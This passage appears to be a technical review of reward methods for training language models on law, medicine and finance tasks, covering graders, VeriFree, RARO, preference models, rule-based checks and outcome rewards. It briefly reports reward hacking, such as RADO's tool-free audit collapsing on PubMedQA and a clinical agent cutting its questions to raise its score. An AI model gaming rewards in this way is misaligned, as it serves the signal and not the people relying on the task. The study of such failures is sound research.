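The policy scored 15.0 before training and 23.1 after training to imitate the reference answers. Both graders did better than the program, and the small one did about as well as the model it learned from. Soft rewards helped with two of the algorithms but not with REINFORCE++, and they made little difference on school mathematics, where matches are easier to judge. In a longer experiment, the policy trained using the 7B grader reached 35.0 per cent with 100,000 training questions. The policy trained using the program fell from 26.2 per cent with 20,000 questions to 16.9 per cent with 100,000.

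Su and colleagues argue that developers need few expert labels for the grader, because different models give nearly the same verdicts once they can see an expert's answer. The kappa between Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o was above 0.88 on these subjects. But both raters are language models, and Han and Kim's experiments showed that graders can come to agree more with each other without agreeing more with people. The small grader also learned from the 72B model, which marked the final test and so decided whether the policy trained with that grader had improved.

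The exam questions are also narrower than the work of a doctor or a lawyer, because each has one official answer, usually a short one. Removing the multiple-choice options may have made some of the marking unfair, since a question such as "Which of these is a symptom?" can have many correct answers without the list. Su and colleagues report results only for broad groups of subjects, so the gains in law and medicine are unknown.

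### Where these graders go wrong

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared such graders' verdicts with people's. Its main test has 1,000 questions, each with a reference answer, one correct answer and one wrong one, and at least two people labelled every answer. The 7B grader from *Crossing the Reward Bridge* judged 94.0 per cent of the answers correctly. Much of a grader's accuracy comes from having the reference answer. Another model, Qwen3-32B, was right 95.8 per cent of the time with the reference and 78.9 per cent without it, where guessing would give 50. These results support the claim about expert answers better than the agreement between two models does.

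Yan and colleagues then built a harder test from 1,000 answers on which five strong models had split three to two. The 7B grader's reported score fell to 72.2 per cent, although its results for each type of answer imply about 67. Only 291 of the 1,000 answers were correct, so a grader that rejected everything would have scored 70.9. The best graders reached 87.9 per cent. Such disputed answers are a minority in exam questions, but they may be much more common in legal memos or replies to patients.

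Many of the mistakes were about form, such as rejecting correct answers that listed values in a different order or left a formula unsimplified. Graders also had more trouble with written answers that had to be judged by meaning. GPT-4o was right on 93.3 per cent of answers that had to contain a specific term or phrase, but on 85.3 per cent of those that only had to mean the same thing. Professional answers mostly have to be judged by meaning, and they are usually much longer. The benchmark leaves out open-ended questions, and more than half of its items are mathematics.

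Two graders with similar accuracy can also make opposite mistakes. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a different benchmark with the same name, tested graders on about 4,000 questions in mathematics and science. In one setting, xVerify-8B, a model trained to check answers, was right on 81.6 per cent of the mathematics items but accepted only 55.8 per cent of the correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, was right on 78.2 per cent and accepted 92.0 per cent of the correct answers, but it also accepted more wrong ones. Using xVerify-8B to assign rewards would therefore leave many correct answers unrewarded, while Qwen2.5-7B would reward more wrong ones.

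Yan and colleagues also trained the same small policy on mathematics with several graders, and those that did well on their benchmark generally produced better policies. Weak graders could leave the policy worse than before training.

### Using the policy's own probabilities

*Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriFree, a method that avoids a grader's mistakes by not using a grader. The policy reads a question and writes its reasoning, and a program stops it just before it gives an answer. The program then inserts the expert's answer, and the reward is the probability that the policy assigns to that exact text.

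The formula comes from ordinary RLVR. Let x be the question, z the policy's reasoning, y an answer it might give next, and y* the reference answer. Let π(y | x, z) be the probability that the policy gives y after that reasoning. If y* is the only correct answer, a perfect checker gives 1 when y = y* and 0 otherwise. The average reward over all the answers the policy might give is

sum over y of π(y | x, z) × [1 if y = y*, otherwise 0] = π(y* | x, z).

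Every term except the one for y* is zero, so only the probability of y* remains. Suppose that after some reasoning the policy has a 60 per cent chance of giving the correct answer. A checker that marked ten sampled answers would give about six of them a 1 and the rest a 0. VeriFree gives the reasoning a reward of 0.6 directly, which avoids the randomness of sampling answers. Zhou and colleagues prove that VeriFree's updates are never noisier, on average, than the checker's.

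VeriFree's update has two parts. One makes reasoning with a high reward more likely, and the other makes the reference answer more likely after the policy's reasoning, weighted by the reward. If the policy wrongly calculates that there are 7 apples when the reference answer is 6, training it to write 6 anyway would teach it to ignore its own reasoning. VeriFree gives that example little weight because the policy was unlikely to write 6.

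On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, VeriFree did about as well as training with a grader:

| 8-billion-parameter model | All subjects | Law | Health | Business | Economics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.8 | 31.4 | 60.4 | 65.9 | 69.0 |
| Trained with a model as grader | 65.9 | 35.4 | 64.9 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| Trained with VeriFree | 67.2 | 37.3 | 64.3 | 74.1 | 74.8 |

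These gains are weak evidence about professional writing, because Zhou and colleagues kept only training questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens (words or parts of words) and tested the policy on multiple-choice questions.

Long answers get very small rewards because the reward is the probability of the expert's answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the policy gives each token a probability of 0.9, the reward is 0.9⁶ = 0.53 for six tokens and 0.9¹⁰⁰ = 0.00003 for a hundred. VeriFree subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so rewards this small would hardly change the policy. Using the logarithm of the probability, or an average per token, would avoid such small values.

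It wouldn't fix the problem of wording. Suppose that after one piece of reasoning, the policy is certain to advise that the feverish child see a doctor today, but could say so in 1,000 equally likely ways. The expert's sentence then has a probability of 0.001. After another piece of reasoning, the policy has only a 50% chance of giving that advice, but the reasoning is closer to the expert's style and leaves just 100 equally likely ways of saying it. The expert's sentence now has a probability of 0.5 / 100, or 0.005. The worse reasoning gets five times the reward because it makes the expert's wording more likely.

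Zhou and colleagues report that a single reference answer gives enough signal even when other answers are valid. This is plausible when the answer has few variants, such as 8/5 and 1.6, but much less likely when it is a page of advice.

### A critic that looks for the expert's answer

Another way to handle different wordings is to train a model to read and compare answers. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) does this with a method called RARO, which needs only questions and experts' answers. One language model acts as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and answers it. The critic sees the question with the expert's and the policy's answers, unlabelled, and reasons about which is the expert's, though it can also declare a tie.

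The critic gets a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer, and the policy gets 1 when the critic picks the policy's answer instead. If the critic declares a tie, each gets a fixed partial reward. The best validation results on mathematics came with 0.55 for the critic and 0.6 for the policy. With these values, a critic that can't tell the answers apart earns more by declaring a tie than by guessing, which earns 0.5 on average. It should pick an answer only when its probability of being right is above 55 per cent.

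Training alternates between the roles of critic and policy, so the critic has to keep finding new differences as the policy improves. This helps with professional texts. If every memo from a law firm opens with the same heading, the critic can use the heading to identify the expert only until the policy learns to write it too. After that, the critic needs another clue, which might be the quality of the argument. The critic also practises on answers from earlier in training, which helps it keep recognising old mistakes.

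Cai and colleagues tested the method on three tasks: combining four whole numbers to make 24 (Countdown), solving harder mathematics problems from the DeepMath collection, and writing poems. GPT-5 judged each poem against one by an expert. One of the alternatives in the table, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains a policy on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, without a separate reward model.

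| Training | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Poems preferred to the expert's, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Imitating the expert's answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| DPO, with the expert's answer preferred | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Reward from the probability of the expert's answer | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| RLVR with an answer checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

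RARO did better than every alternative that had no checker. It achieved 94 per cent of the improvement that a checker gave on Countdown, but only about 60 per cent on DeepMath. The reward based on probabilities, which resembles VeriFree's but uses the logarithm or a per-token measure, was the best alternative on DeepMath. It was close to useless on poetry, where one prompt can have many good answers. The poetry result fits the problem with wordings, but the reward also failed on Countdown, where Cai and colleagues suspect that the small model's probabilities carried too little information.

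The critic is also useful after training. Cai and colleagues had the 1.5-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, then used the critic to pick one in a knockout tournament. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 53.6 per cent, even though the critic saw no expert's answer. A critic trained on lawyers' past memos might therefore be able to judge answers to questions that no lawyer has yet answered.

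That is still a guess, because none of the three experiments in *Escaping the Verifier* involved finance, law or medicine, though its lay summary mentions financial analysis as a task the method could suit. The poetry result is the closest to professional writing, but it relies on GPT-5's judgement, which no human readers confirmed.

Developers can also make the worse answer by altering the expert's own text. A model inserts a subtle mistake, such as changing a doctor's dose from 5 milligrams to 50, and a grader learns to find it. Adding a mistake is easier than spotting one, so a fairly weak model could produce training data for a stronger grader, with no new work from experts. The evidence is very preliminary. In small experiments with mathematical proofs, this training brought one strong model's marks closer to those of professional mathematicians but hardly helped weaker models. The inserted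 mistakes may also differ from the ones a policy makes, especially when the policy leaves something out.

*MedGR$^2$* (2025), which trains a reward model for questions about medical images, includes a cruder version. A radiologist's original report gets a score of 10, the same report with some words replaced by synonyms gets 6, and a report with random phrases deleted gets 0. These scores train the reward model to deduct 4 points out of 10 for wording that differs from the radiologist's, though part of that deduction may be fair because a synonym can change the meaning of a medical term.

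### From choices to scores

Instead of assuming that the expert's answer is the better one, researchers can ask experts to choose. The usual way to turn choices into a reward is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that the chance of an expert preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

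Suppose a reward model gives one draft brief a score of 2.0 and another 1.2. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a lawyer prefers the first brief is 1 / (1 + e^−0.8) = 0.69. Training adjusts the scores to make the lawyers' actual choices more likely. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability. If the lawyer picks the first brief, the penalty is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the lawyer picks the second, the penalty is −ln 0.31 = 1.17, and the model changes more.

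After training, the reward model can score a single new answer without a rubric or a reference. A score of 2.0 means nothing on its own, because adding 5 to every score would not change the model's predictions about which answers experts prefer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore describes such a model as a proxy learned from comparisons rather than a measuring device. The lack of a fixed zero point does little harm in GRPO, which also uses only the differences between scores.

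The same text warns that the choice of pairs limits what the model can learn. If every rejected answer is obviously bad, the model may learn to recognise bad formatting or needless refusals but not subtle falsehoods. A set of 10,000 pairs could therefore be of little use to a law firm if a first-year law student could have picked the better answer in every pair.

### Whose preferences the reward models learned

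Several recent projects train reward models or policies on preferences in these three fields. *PrivMedChat* (2026) covers conversations with patients, *Med-RewardBench* (2025) covers questions about medical images, and *LegalRewardBench* (2026) covers legal questions. In finance, *FinTrace* (2026) trains models to do research with software tools, and *Hindsight Preference Optimization for Financial Time Series Advisory* (2026) trains a model to give advice on market data. The table shows where their preferences came from.

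| Project | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | What decided the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PrivMedChat* | A physician's original reply | A reply by a model told to act as a non-expert | A fixed rule |
| *Med-RewardBench* | Answer by a 72-billion-parameter model | Answer by a 2-billion-parameter model | A fixed rule |
| *LegalRewardBench* | Highest-scoring of six model answers | Lowest-scoring of the six | GPT-5.2, using a reference answer |
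| *FinTrace* | The reference solution | The trained model's own attempt | Claude Sonnet 4.6, keeping only pairs the reference won |
| *Hindsight Preference Optimization for Financial Time Series Advisory* | Higher-ranked advice | Lower-ranked advice | Pixtral Large, knowing what the market did next |

None of the five projects had a doctor, lawyer or analyst choose between two answers. The last project reports that no human expert validated its preferences. The finance reward models that Pan and colleagues survey don't use such expert comparisons either. One, Fin-PRM, was trained on Chinese multiple-choice exam questions, and another project, Fin-o1, uses rules for accuracy, format and length.

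*ClinAlign* learns from clinicians' preferences, while Yang and colleagues and *GDPval* collected experts' choices to evaluate models. Few projects train on experts' choices, and at $3.20 per choice, cost alone doesn't explain why. The argument that experts can teach a reward simply by choosing between answers has had little testing in these fields, because models have done most of the choosing.

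*PrivMedChat* is the only one of the five that certainly starts from clinicians' ordinary work, but its design can teach the reward model the wrong preferences. A person wrote every preferred reply and a non-expert model wrote every rejected one, so the reward model may learn to recognise human writing more than medical judgement. The researchers told the non-expert model to give brief, general guidance and to avoid a detailed list of possible diagnoses. They limited the length of its replies so that the reward model couldn't simply prefer the longer one. But the reward model can still learn that a detailed reply is better than a general one, which is not always true for a worried parent. An optional filter makes this worse by using the density of medical terms as one sign of quality.

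The scoring formula can also introduce an unintended preference. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) scores an answer by adding up the logarithms of its token probabilities. These are negative, so longer answers tend to score lower. At an average probability of 0.9 per token, a 100-token answer scores about −10.5 and a 200-token answer about −21, however good the extra 100 tokens are. *RPRO* (2025), which ranks five chains of medical reasoning at a time, avoids this by dividing by the number of tokens.

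### A legal question with two good answers

Most of these methods assume that an answer that differs from the expert's is worse. This assumption is nearly always right for a question about the dose of paracetamol, but it is less reliable when competent professionals could reach different conclusions.

Suppose an employment contract says that for a year after leaving, an employee may not "work for any competitor within 50 miles". She leaves and works from home, 10 miles from her old office, for a competitor based 200 miles away. One lawyer could argue that she is in breach because she does the work within 50 miles. Another could argue that she isn't, because the competitor is not within 50 miles and a court may read an unclear restriction in the employee's favour. Assume that no court in the area has ruled on similar wording, so both views are defensible.

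The first lawyer's reference answer is "in breach". The policy writes three answers. Answer A reaches the same conclusion with the same argument. Answer B argues carefully for the opposite conclusion. Answer C says that she is in breach because she works for a competitor, and ignores the 50-mile limit.

A grader that compares only the conclusions gives A and C a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. Suppose ten lawyers compare the answers instead. Seven prefer A to B, and nine prefer B to C. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 7 to 3 split means a score difference of ln(7/3) = 0.85, and a 9 to 1 split means a difference of ln 9 = 2.20. If C scores 0, then B scores 2.20 and A scores 3.05.

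| Answer | Reward for matching the conclusion | GRPO advantage | Score from lawyers' choices | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: in breach, sound argument | 1 | +0.71 | 3.05 | +1.01 |
| B: not in breach, sound argument | 0 | −1.41 | 2.20 | +0.35 |
| C: in breach, ignores the 50-mile limit | 1 | +0.71 | 0 | −1.36 |

A reward based on the reference answer trains the policy to write more answers like C and fewer like B, while a reward based on the lawyers' choices does the opposite. A real reward model would do worse than this, because its training data would rarely include ten lawyers' opinions on one pair and it would have to estimate the scores from choices about other questions.

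VeriFree can also reward one-sided reasoning. If the policy's reasoning weighs both readings of the contract fairly, the policy might give "in breach" a probability of 0.5. If its reasoning leaves out the second reading, that probability might be 0.95. The one-sided reasoning gets almost twice the reward, so training would make the policy more confident and less thorough.

RARO could cope better, because its critic can declare a tie between two good answers. Whether it does depends on whose memos it learned from. If the lawyers who wrote them mostly acted for employers, "in breach" is a reliable sign of the expert's answer, and the policy will learn to favour employers. If their conclusions varied, the critic would have to rely on something else, perhaps the argument. RARO is also limited in what it can teach, because the critic is rewarded for finding the expert's answer even when it is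 the weaker of the two. A policy that became clearly better than the lawyers would be easy to identify and would lose reward.

The filter in *FinTrace* removes evidence against the assumption that the reference solution is better. Suppose that in 100 comparisons the reference wins 60, ties 25 and loses 15. The filter keeps only the 60 wins. This is a reasonable way to get a clean signal if the other 40 verdicts are mostly the judge's mistakes. But if some of the 15 losses are genuine, the policy never learns from the cases where it did better than the reference.

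Supporters can reply that the assumption needs to hold only on average. Early in training, most answers that differ from a good lawyer's are probably worse, and a reward that is right four times in five may still be useful. This argument becomes less convincing as the policy improves, because more of the remaining differences will be matters of style or legitimate disagreement. It is also weakest on hard questions, which are the ones clients are most likely to pay a lawyer to answer.

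A laboratory could collect a second reference answer from another lawyer and reward the policy for matching either one. Answer B would then be rewarded, but this would take a second expert's time, and answer C would still get full marks because its conclusion matches. Catching C requires a person or a model to read the argument. A first step that takes less expert time is to have each expert note whether a competent colleague could reach a different conclusion. The laboratory could then use reference answers for the settled questions and reserve expert comparisons for the rest.

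## Checking reasoning against rules, sources and outcomes

When a question has a settled answer, the profession has often already written it down. A formulary gives the dose range for paracetamol, a statute sets the deadline for an appeal, and an accounting standard specifies how a company must report a lease. Some researchers therefore want to base the reward on checking a model's reasoning against such texts, without asking an expert about each answer.

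Such a test can be a process reward, which gives credit for each step of the reasoning, so a lucky guess earns less than a sound argument.

### A guideline as a series of checks

Medical researchers who combine the results of many trials have to judge whether the design of each trial could have distorted its result. Reviewers for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes such reviews, assess this "risk of bias" with a fixed series of questions. Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, turned the questions into a reward. For the way a trial assigned patients to treatments, the rules are:

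1. If the trial doesn't report how it assigned patients, the risk is moderate.
2. If the method wasn't random, the risk is high.
3. If staff could predict the next assignment, the risk is moderate.
4. If the groups probably differed at the start, the risk is high.
5. Otherwise, the risk is low.

The policy reads the trial report, names each step, gives it a label such as "random" or "non-random", and ends with a verdict. A program compares all of this with an answer key:

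reward = sum over the steps of (a × name correct + b × label correct) + verdict correct,

where a and b are fixed weights. Suppose both are 0.1 and the trial has a low risk of bias. An answer that gets all four steps right and says "low" earns 0.4 + 0.4 + 1 = 1.8. Another answer says that staff could predict the assignments but still concludes "low", which breaks the third rule. It earns 1.7. A reward for the verdict alone would give both answers 1.

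Experts supplied the verdicts in the answer key, which come from published reviews. The step labels come from Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model that was given each trial report together with the correct verdict. Two master's students in language processing checked 20 cases and found 96.7 per cent of the labels correct. The program's comparison is exact, but it rewards the policy for agreeing with another model's reading of the trial. Only one set of labels leads to a low risk, so anyone who knows that the verdict is "low" can fill in those labels without reading the report.

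Pronesti and colleagues also prove that training on such a reward favours correct reasoning, under certain assumptions. Let p be the share of the policy's answers that reason correctly, μc and μi the average rewards of correct and incorrect reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large GRPO group, the average advantages are:

correct reasoning: (1 − p)(μc − μi) / σ

incorrect reasoning: −p(μc − μi) / σ

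With p = 0.3, μc = 0.8, μi = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, these are +0.84 and −0.36, so training makes correct reasoning more likely.

The proof assumes that the rewards have a finite variance, that the group is large, and that μc is greater than μi, meaning that correct reasoning earns a higher reward on average. The theorem's conclusion, that correct reasoning has a positive advantage on average, follows almost entirely from the last assumption. The same guarantee would hold for a language model's rating if it met the same condition, so the theorem is no reason to prefer rules. The guarantee covers only averages, so a badly reasoned answer can still get a positive advantage in a group of 16, the size used in the experiment.

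### What the step checks added

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on three sets of trials. The figures are macro-F1 scores for the final verdict, as percentages.

| Training | CochraneForest | RoBBR, Cochrane reviews | RoBBR, other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 34.1 | 34.5 |
| Imitating worked examples | 36.9 | 32.4 | 31.9 |
| Reward for the verdict | 70.2 | 58.0 | 45.1 |
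| Reward for the verdict and the steps | 76.7 | 58.5 | 47.2 |

The step checks added 6.5 points on CochraneForest, the gain the abstract reports, but only 0.5 and 2.1 points on the other two sets. CochraneForest is also the set most similar to most of the training data.

Most of the improvement came from the reviewers' verdicts. When Pronesti and colleagues rewarded the steps but not the verdict, the policy scored 35.3 on CochraneForest, barely better than without training. This weakens the case that written rules can replace expert verdicts, because a policy that had learned to label the steps correctly could have worked out the verdict from the rules.

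The trained policy followed its own reasoning more often. Its verdict matched its step labels in 89.5 per cent of cases, compared with 50.7 per cent for the best of three much larger untrained models. The published figures conflict slightly, though. The verdict was both correct and consistent with the labels in 75.0 per cent of cases, so accuracy could be at most 85.5 per cent, even if every inconsistent verdict were correct. The paper reports 87.9 per cent.

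A more common kind of process reward uses a language model to score each step. Med-PRM, for example, checks medical reasoning against guidelines. Adding its scores to the verdict reward gave an F1 of 53.4 on CochraneForest, and using GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, as the step judge instead gave 56.1. Both are far below the 70.2 from the verdict reward alone, although the paper's text describes them as an improvement on it. This was a hard test for Med-PRM because nobody had trained it to assess risk of bias, but the results suggest that unreliable step scores can be worse than none. The same might happen with Fin-PRM, the financial reward model trained on Chinese exam questions, on a task unlike an exam, such as valuing a company.

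### A checker with a calculator and a search engine

Few professional tasks come with a decision tree. In *RADO*, Tan, Chu and colleagues (2026) tried to check reasoning in finance, law and biomedicine without one. They argue that one wrong step spoils a chain of reasoning, so finding an error should be easier than writing a flawless answer.

Their system has three models. The policy answers a question. A reward model sees the answer and the correct solution, and gives the reasoning and the final answer a 0 or 1 each. An audit model then judges whether the reward model's verdict is right, and can use arithmetic functions and a web search to do so. The researchers train the reward model to prefer verdicts that pass the audit, with people correcting difficult cases. After two rounds, the reward model supplies the GRPO reward:

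reward = format × reasoning × answer,

where each part is 0 or 1. A correct answer with faulty reasoning therefore earns nothing.

The benefit is clearest in arithmetic, where a calculator catches errors that a language model might miss. In one published example, a company's obligations rise from $965 million to $1,102 million, and the policy model gives the increase as 14.23 per cent. The correct figure is 137 / 965, or 14.20 per cent.

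The table shows accuracy in per cent. The middle columns give results for the same model trained with the best of seven simpler methods, and for a version whose audit model had no tools.

| Test | Untrained | Best without an audit model | RADO without tools | RADO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (legal reasoning) | 73.9 | 77.3 | 77.2 | 81.1 |
| FinQA (figures in company reports) | 66.8 | 76.7 | 74.4 | 81.5 |
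| Stock prediction | 51.3 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 52.6 |
| MMLU professional medicine | 75.4 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 80.5 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research questions) | 62.4 | 75.8 | 60.8 | 80.4 |

RADO scored highest on all five tests, beating the best simpler method by about 4 to 5 points on every test except stock prediction. LegalBench supplied questions for both training and testing, and the financial training data are FinQA questions with reasoning added, so the gains in law and finance may not carry over to other kinds of question. The medical policy trained on a separate collection of exam questions, which makes its results more convincing. But the MMLU test has only 272 questions, so the 5-point gain there means about 14 more correct answers.

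Removing the tools lowered the PubMedQA score by almost 20 points and left the policy worse than before training. Tan and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking. The size of the drop is puzzling, because the trained audit model searched the web in only about 10 per cent of cases and the answer to a PubMedQA question is always yes, no or maybe.

The evidence that the reasoning itself improved is weak. Three outside models each rated the reasoning from 1 to 7, once in each of the three fields. RADO never led by more than 0.12 points, and it trailed GPT-OSS-20B in two of the nine comparisons. Three experts with financial backgrounds gave RADO's reasoning an average of 6.40 on 20 questions, but the paper doesn't report their averages for the competing systems.

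All five tests have an answer key, and the reward model receives the correct answer as input. RADO therefore adds a check on the reasoning to ordinary RLVR but still requires known answers.

### Giving credit for useful questions

A doctor who hears about a feverish child usually asks something before giving advice. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, studied how to reward this with simulated patients. A model with 4 billion parameters can ask about individual findings before it commits to an action. Its basic reward is

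outcome reward = value of the action − 0.03 × number of questions,

where the value depends on the patient's hidden condition. An action worth 0.90 after three questions earns 0.81.

In a task on chest and abdominal pain, training on this reward alone raised the average score from 0.251 to 0.285, but the model achieved this by asking fewer questions, an average of 1.8 instead of 2.5. The best possible policy, which the researchers could calculate exactly, asks about 3.9.

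Murphy and Saenz then added credit for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition:

training reward = outcome reward + λ × (uncertainty before the questions − uncertainty after them).

They measure uncertainty as entropy, which is highest when all the possibilities are equally likely and zero when the condition is certain. Suppose the patient either has an emergency or doesn't, and one answer moves the probability of an emergency from 50 to 90 per cent. Entropy falls by 0.368, from 0.693 to 0.325. With λ = 0.2, the question adds 0.2 × 0.368 = 0.074 to the reward, more than the 0.03 deducted for asking it. With λ = 0.03, it adds only 0.011 and isn't worth asking unless it leads to a better action.

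The model can also lose credit when its question gets an alarming answer. If the answer raises the estimated chance of an emergency from 10 to 50 per cent, uncertainty increases, and the model has to ask further questions to regain the credit.

The extra credit raised the average score to 0.313 over three training runs, although the ranges of the runs overlap. The improvement was clearer for patients at moderate risk. In 67 per cent of these cases, at least one of 12 attempts came close to the best possible score, compared with 38 per cent for the outcome reward. But the model still asked only 2.1 questions on average. Two of the 60 test patients were at high risk, too few to show whether the model had become safer in emergencies.

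The right value of λ also depended on the task. For adjusting doses of a blood-thinning drug, the best policy asks about 2.8 questions. The model asked 1.2 with λ = 0.03, 2.7 with λ = 0.1 and 4.1 with λ = 0.2. Even λ = 0.1 gave a slightly lower average score than no training, so asking about the right number of questions didn't improve decisions overall.

A hospital would find this reward hard to reproduce because calculating it requires the probability of each condition given each combination of findings. The simulator has these probabilities built in, but for real patients someone would have to estimate them from records or expert opinion.

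### Tasks built from filings and statutes

Professional sources can also supply the questions. *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) builds tasks from company filings, court opinions, regulations and similar public documents. It is based on the idea that an analysis is hard to produce but much easier to check once somebody has found the right evidence.

One model agent finds an analysis that the sources could support, collects quotations and works out a reference answer. A program checks that each quotation appears in the source and repeats the arithmetic. A second agent gets the quotations but not the answer and has to reach the same results, and a third compares the two analyses. An agent writes the question only after these checks, along with a list of results that a good answer must contain and errors that fail it outright.

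In one task, the American bank SouthState increased the money it sets aside for bad loans by 33 per cent in six months. The question is whether this means its loans have become riskier. Its total loans grew by 39 per cent over the same period, so the money set aside fell from 1.37 to 1.31 per cent of loans, and the increase is not evidence of riskier loans. A program can check every figure in this argument.

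Chen and colleagues tested whether hiding the reference answer from the second agent matters. They took 133 faults that this step had exposed and showed the faulty analyses, answers included, to two model inspectors in turn. The inspectors identified 57 per cent of the faults and missed 32 per cent entirely. They missed 16 of the 28 cases in which the evidence also supported another reasonable answer.

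The system produced 1,000 finance tasks and 372 law tasks. Two reviewers with backgrounds in finance examined 186 of the finance tasks. Between them they flagged 15, and one of them rechecked those and confirmed a substantial fault in 12, or 6.5 per cent of the tasks examined. In nine of the 12, the marking scheme included a requirement that wasn't in the question, such as a particular subtotal. A policy trained on such a task could lose reward for a good answer.

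The reviewers gave the same verdict on 94.1 per cent of tasks, but most of that agreement was on tasks that neither flagged. One flagged 14 tasks and the second flagged five, with four in common, which gives a kappa of 0.40. The second reviewer missed at least seven of the 12 confirmed faults. The law tasks had only one reviewer, so there is no agreement figure for them. That expert found a fault in one of 50 tasks, and the 95 per cent interval for that rate runs from almost zero to about 11 per cent. Given how many faults the second reviewer missed, another lawyer might have found more.

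Two recent models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, reviewed 50 of the same finance tasks. Both found all five faults that the experts had confirmed, but Claude also flagged nine tasks without a confirmed fault, and GPT-6 Astra flagged seven. Agreement with the experts' verdicts, measured by kappa, was 0.44 for Claude and 0.52 for GPT-6 Astra. On 50 law tasks, Claude flagged one and GPT-6 Astra flagged four, and human review confirmed one fault. Chen and colleagues suggest using models as a first screen. In finance, an expert would then check 12 or 14 tasks instead of 50, but would miss any fault that the model had missed.

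Training on the tasks has improved models, but the tasks have not yet been shown to work as a reward for reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 to imitate successful solutions to 400 finance tasks. It then passed 21.3 per cent of 75 new tasks, up from 6.7 per cent. Its score on an outside benchmark, Finance Agent Benchmark v2, rose from 29.6 to 51.9 per cent, which appears to mean 14 of 27 questions instead of eight. In law, a smaller model went from passing one of 63 new tasks to passing eight.

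### Using what happened next

A reward could also depend on whether the patient recovered, the client won or the investment made money, without using rules or expert judgement. The earlier project on market advice, *Hindsight Preference Optimization for Financial Time Series Advisory*, comes close to this because its judge ranked the advice knowing what the market did next. Murphy and Saenz also trained on outcomes, but only those of simulated patients.

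Real outcomes often come too late. A five-year survival rate takes five years to measure, and a lawsuit can take nearly as long. Old records avoid the wait, but they show only what followed the treatment the doctor chose. If the model proposes eight different plans for one patient, the record can show the outcome of at most one. Markets are more convenient because a share price moves whether or not the model recommends buying, so one price history can score every answer in a group.

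Prices also depend heavily on chance. In RADO's stock-prediction test, a model uses five days of Twitter posts to predict whether a share will rise or fall on the next trading day. RADO scored 52.6 per cent, the highest of the 12 models compared, but guessing would get about half right. Tan and colleagues used this task only as a test. As a training signal, it would often penalise careful analysis and reward lucky guesses.

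In medicine too, a sound decision can end badly by chance. Suppose one treatment works for 80 per cent of patients and another for 70 per cent. If one patient gets each, the better treatment succeeds and the worse one fails with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The reverse happens with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. So when the two results differ, they favour the worse treatment 37 per cent of the time. Including more patients reduces the effect of chance, but a trial would need about 290 patients on each treatment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

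More data won't remove confounding, which arises when something else affects both the decision and the outcome. Doctors send the sickest children to hospital, for example, so children in hospital may do worse even if hospital care helps. Here are invented figures for 1,000 children:

| | Recovered after going to hospital | Recovered after staying at home |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 64 of 80 (80%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
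| Mildly ill | 99 of 100 (99%) | 784 of 800 (98%) |
| All children | 163 of 180 (91%) | 796 of 820 (97%) |

Hospital care is better for both groups, but the totals make staying at home look better. A reward based on the totals would teach the policy to keep severely ill children out of hospital. A developer can correct for severity if the records include it, but doctors often act on things they never write down, such as how a child looks. Yang and colleagues raise a similar objection to using court results, which depend on the strength of the case as well as the quality of the brief.

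Outcomes from simulated patients aren't delayed or confounded, but Murphy and Saenz still found that rewarding outcomes led their model to ask too few questions. A correct outcome measure therefore isn't enough to make a model's procedure careful.

### When the rule asks for judgement

Codified rules often depend on words that a program can't apply. International accounting standards, for example, require a company to set money aside for a lawsuit if it will more likely than not have to pay and can estimate the amount. A program can compare a probability with 50 per cent, but a lawyer has to estimate the probability. The law often requires people to act "reasonably", and two judges may disagree about what that means in a particular case.

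The risk-of-bias rules have the same problem. Pronesti and colleagues use 30 steps to cover nine types of bias. Only eight of those steps simply ask whether the trial reported something or made it available. Others ask whether the researchers handled missing data in an "appropriate" way, or whether keeping patients unaware of their treatment was "effective". Once these questions are answered, the decision tree determines the verdict. A program that checks the answers against a key therefore only applies the judgement of whoever wrote the key.

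Rules can also conflict. For a patient with a stent and a bleeding ulcer, guidance on heart disease may favour continuing aspirin, while guidance on ulcers favours stopping it. Someone has to decide which risk is greater for that patient, and a reward that checks only one guideline will teach the policy to ignore the other.

A search engine may not settle such questions. In one of Tan and colleagues' published examples, a contract clause waives claims for punitive damages, and the policy is asked whether the clause caps liability. The question gives a time limit and a maximum amount as examples of a cap. The policy answers "no", but the correct answer in the key is "yes". The audit model's search returns some pages on limiting liability and others on gyms and car hire, and the audit model labels the reward model's rejection of the policy's answer as correct. A lawyer could defend either answer,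 so the reward depends on which one is in the answer key.

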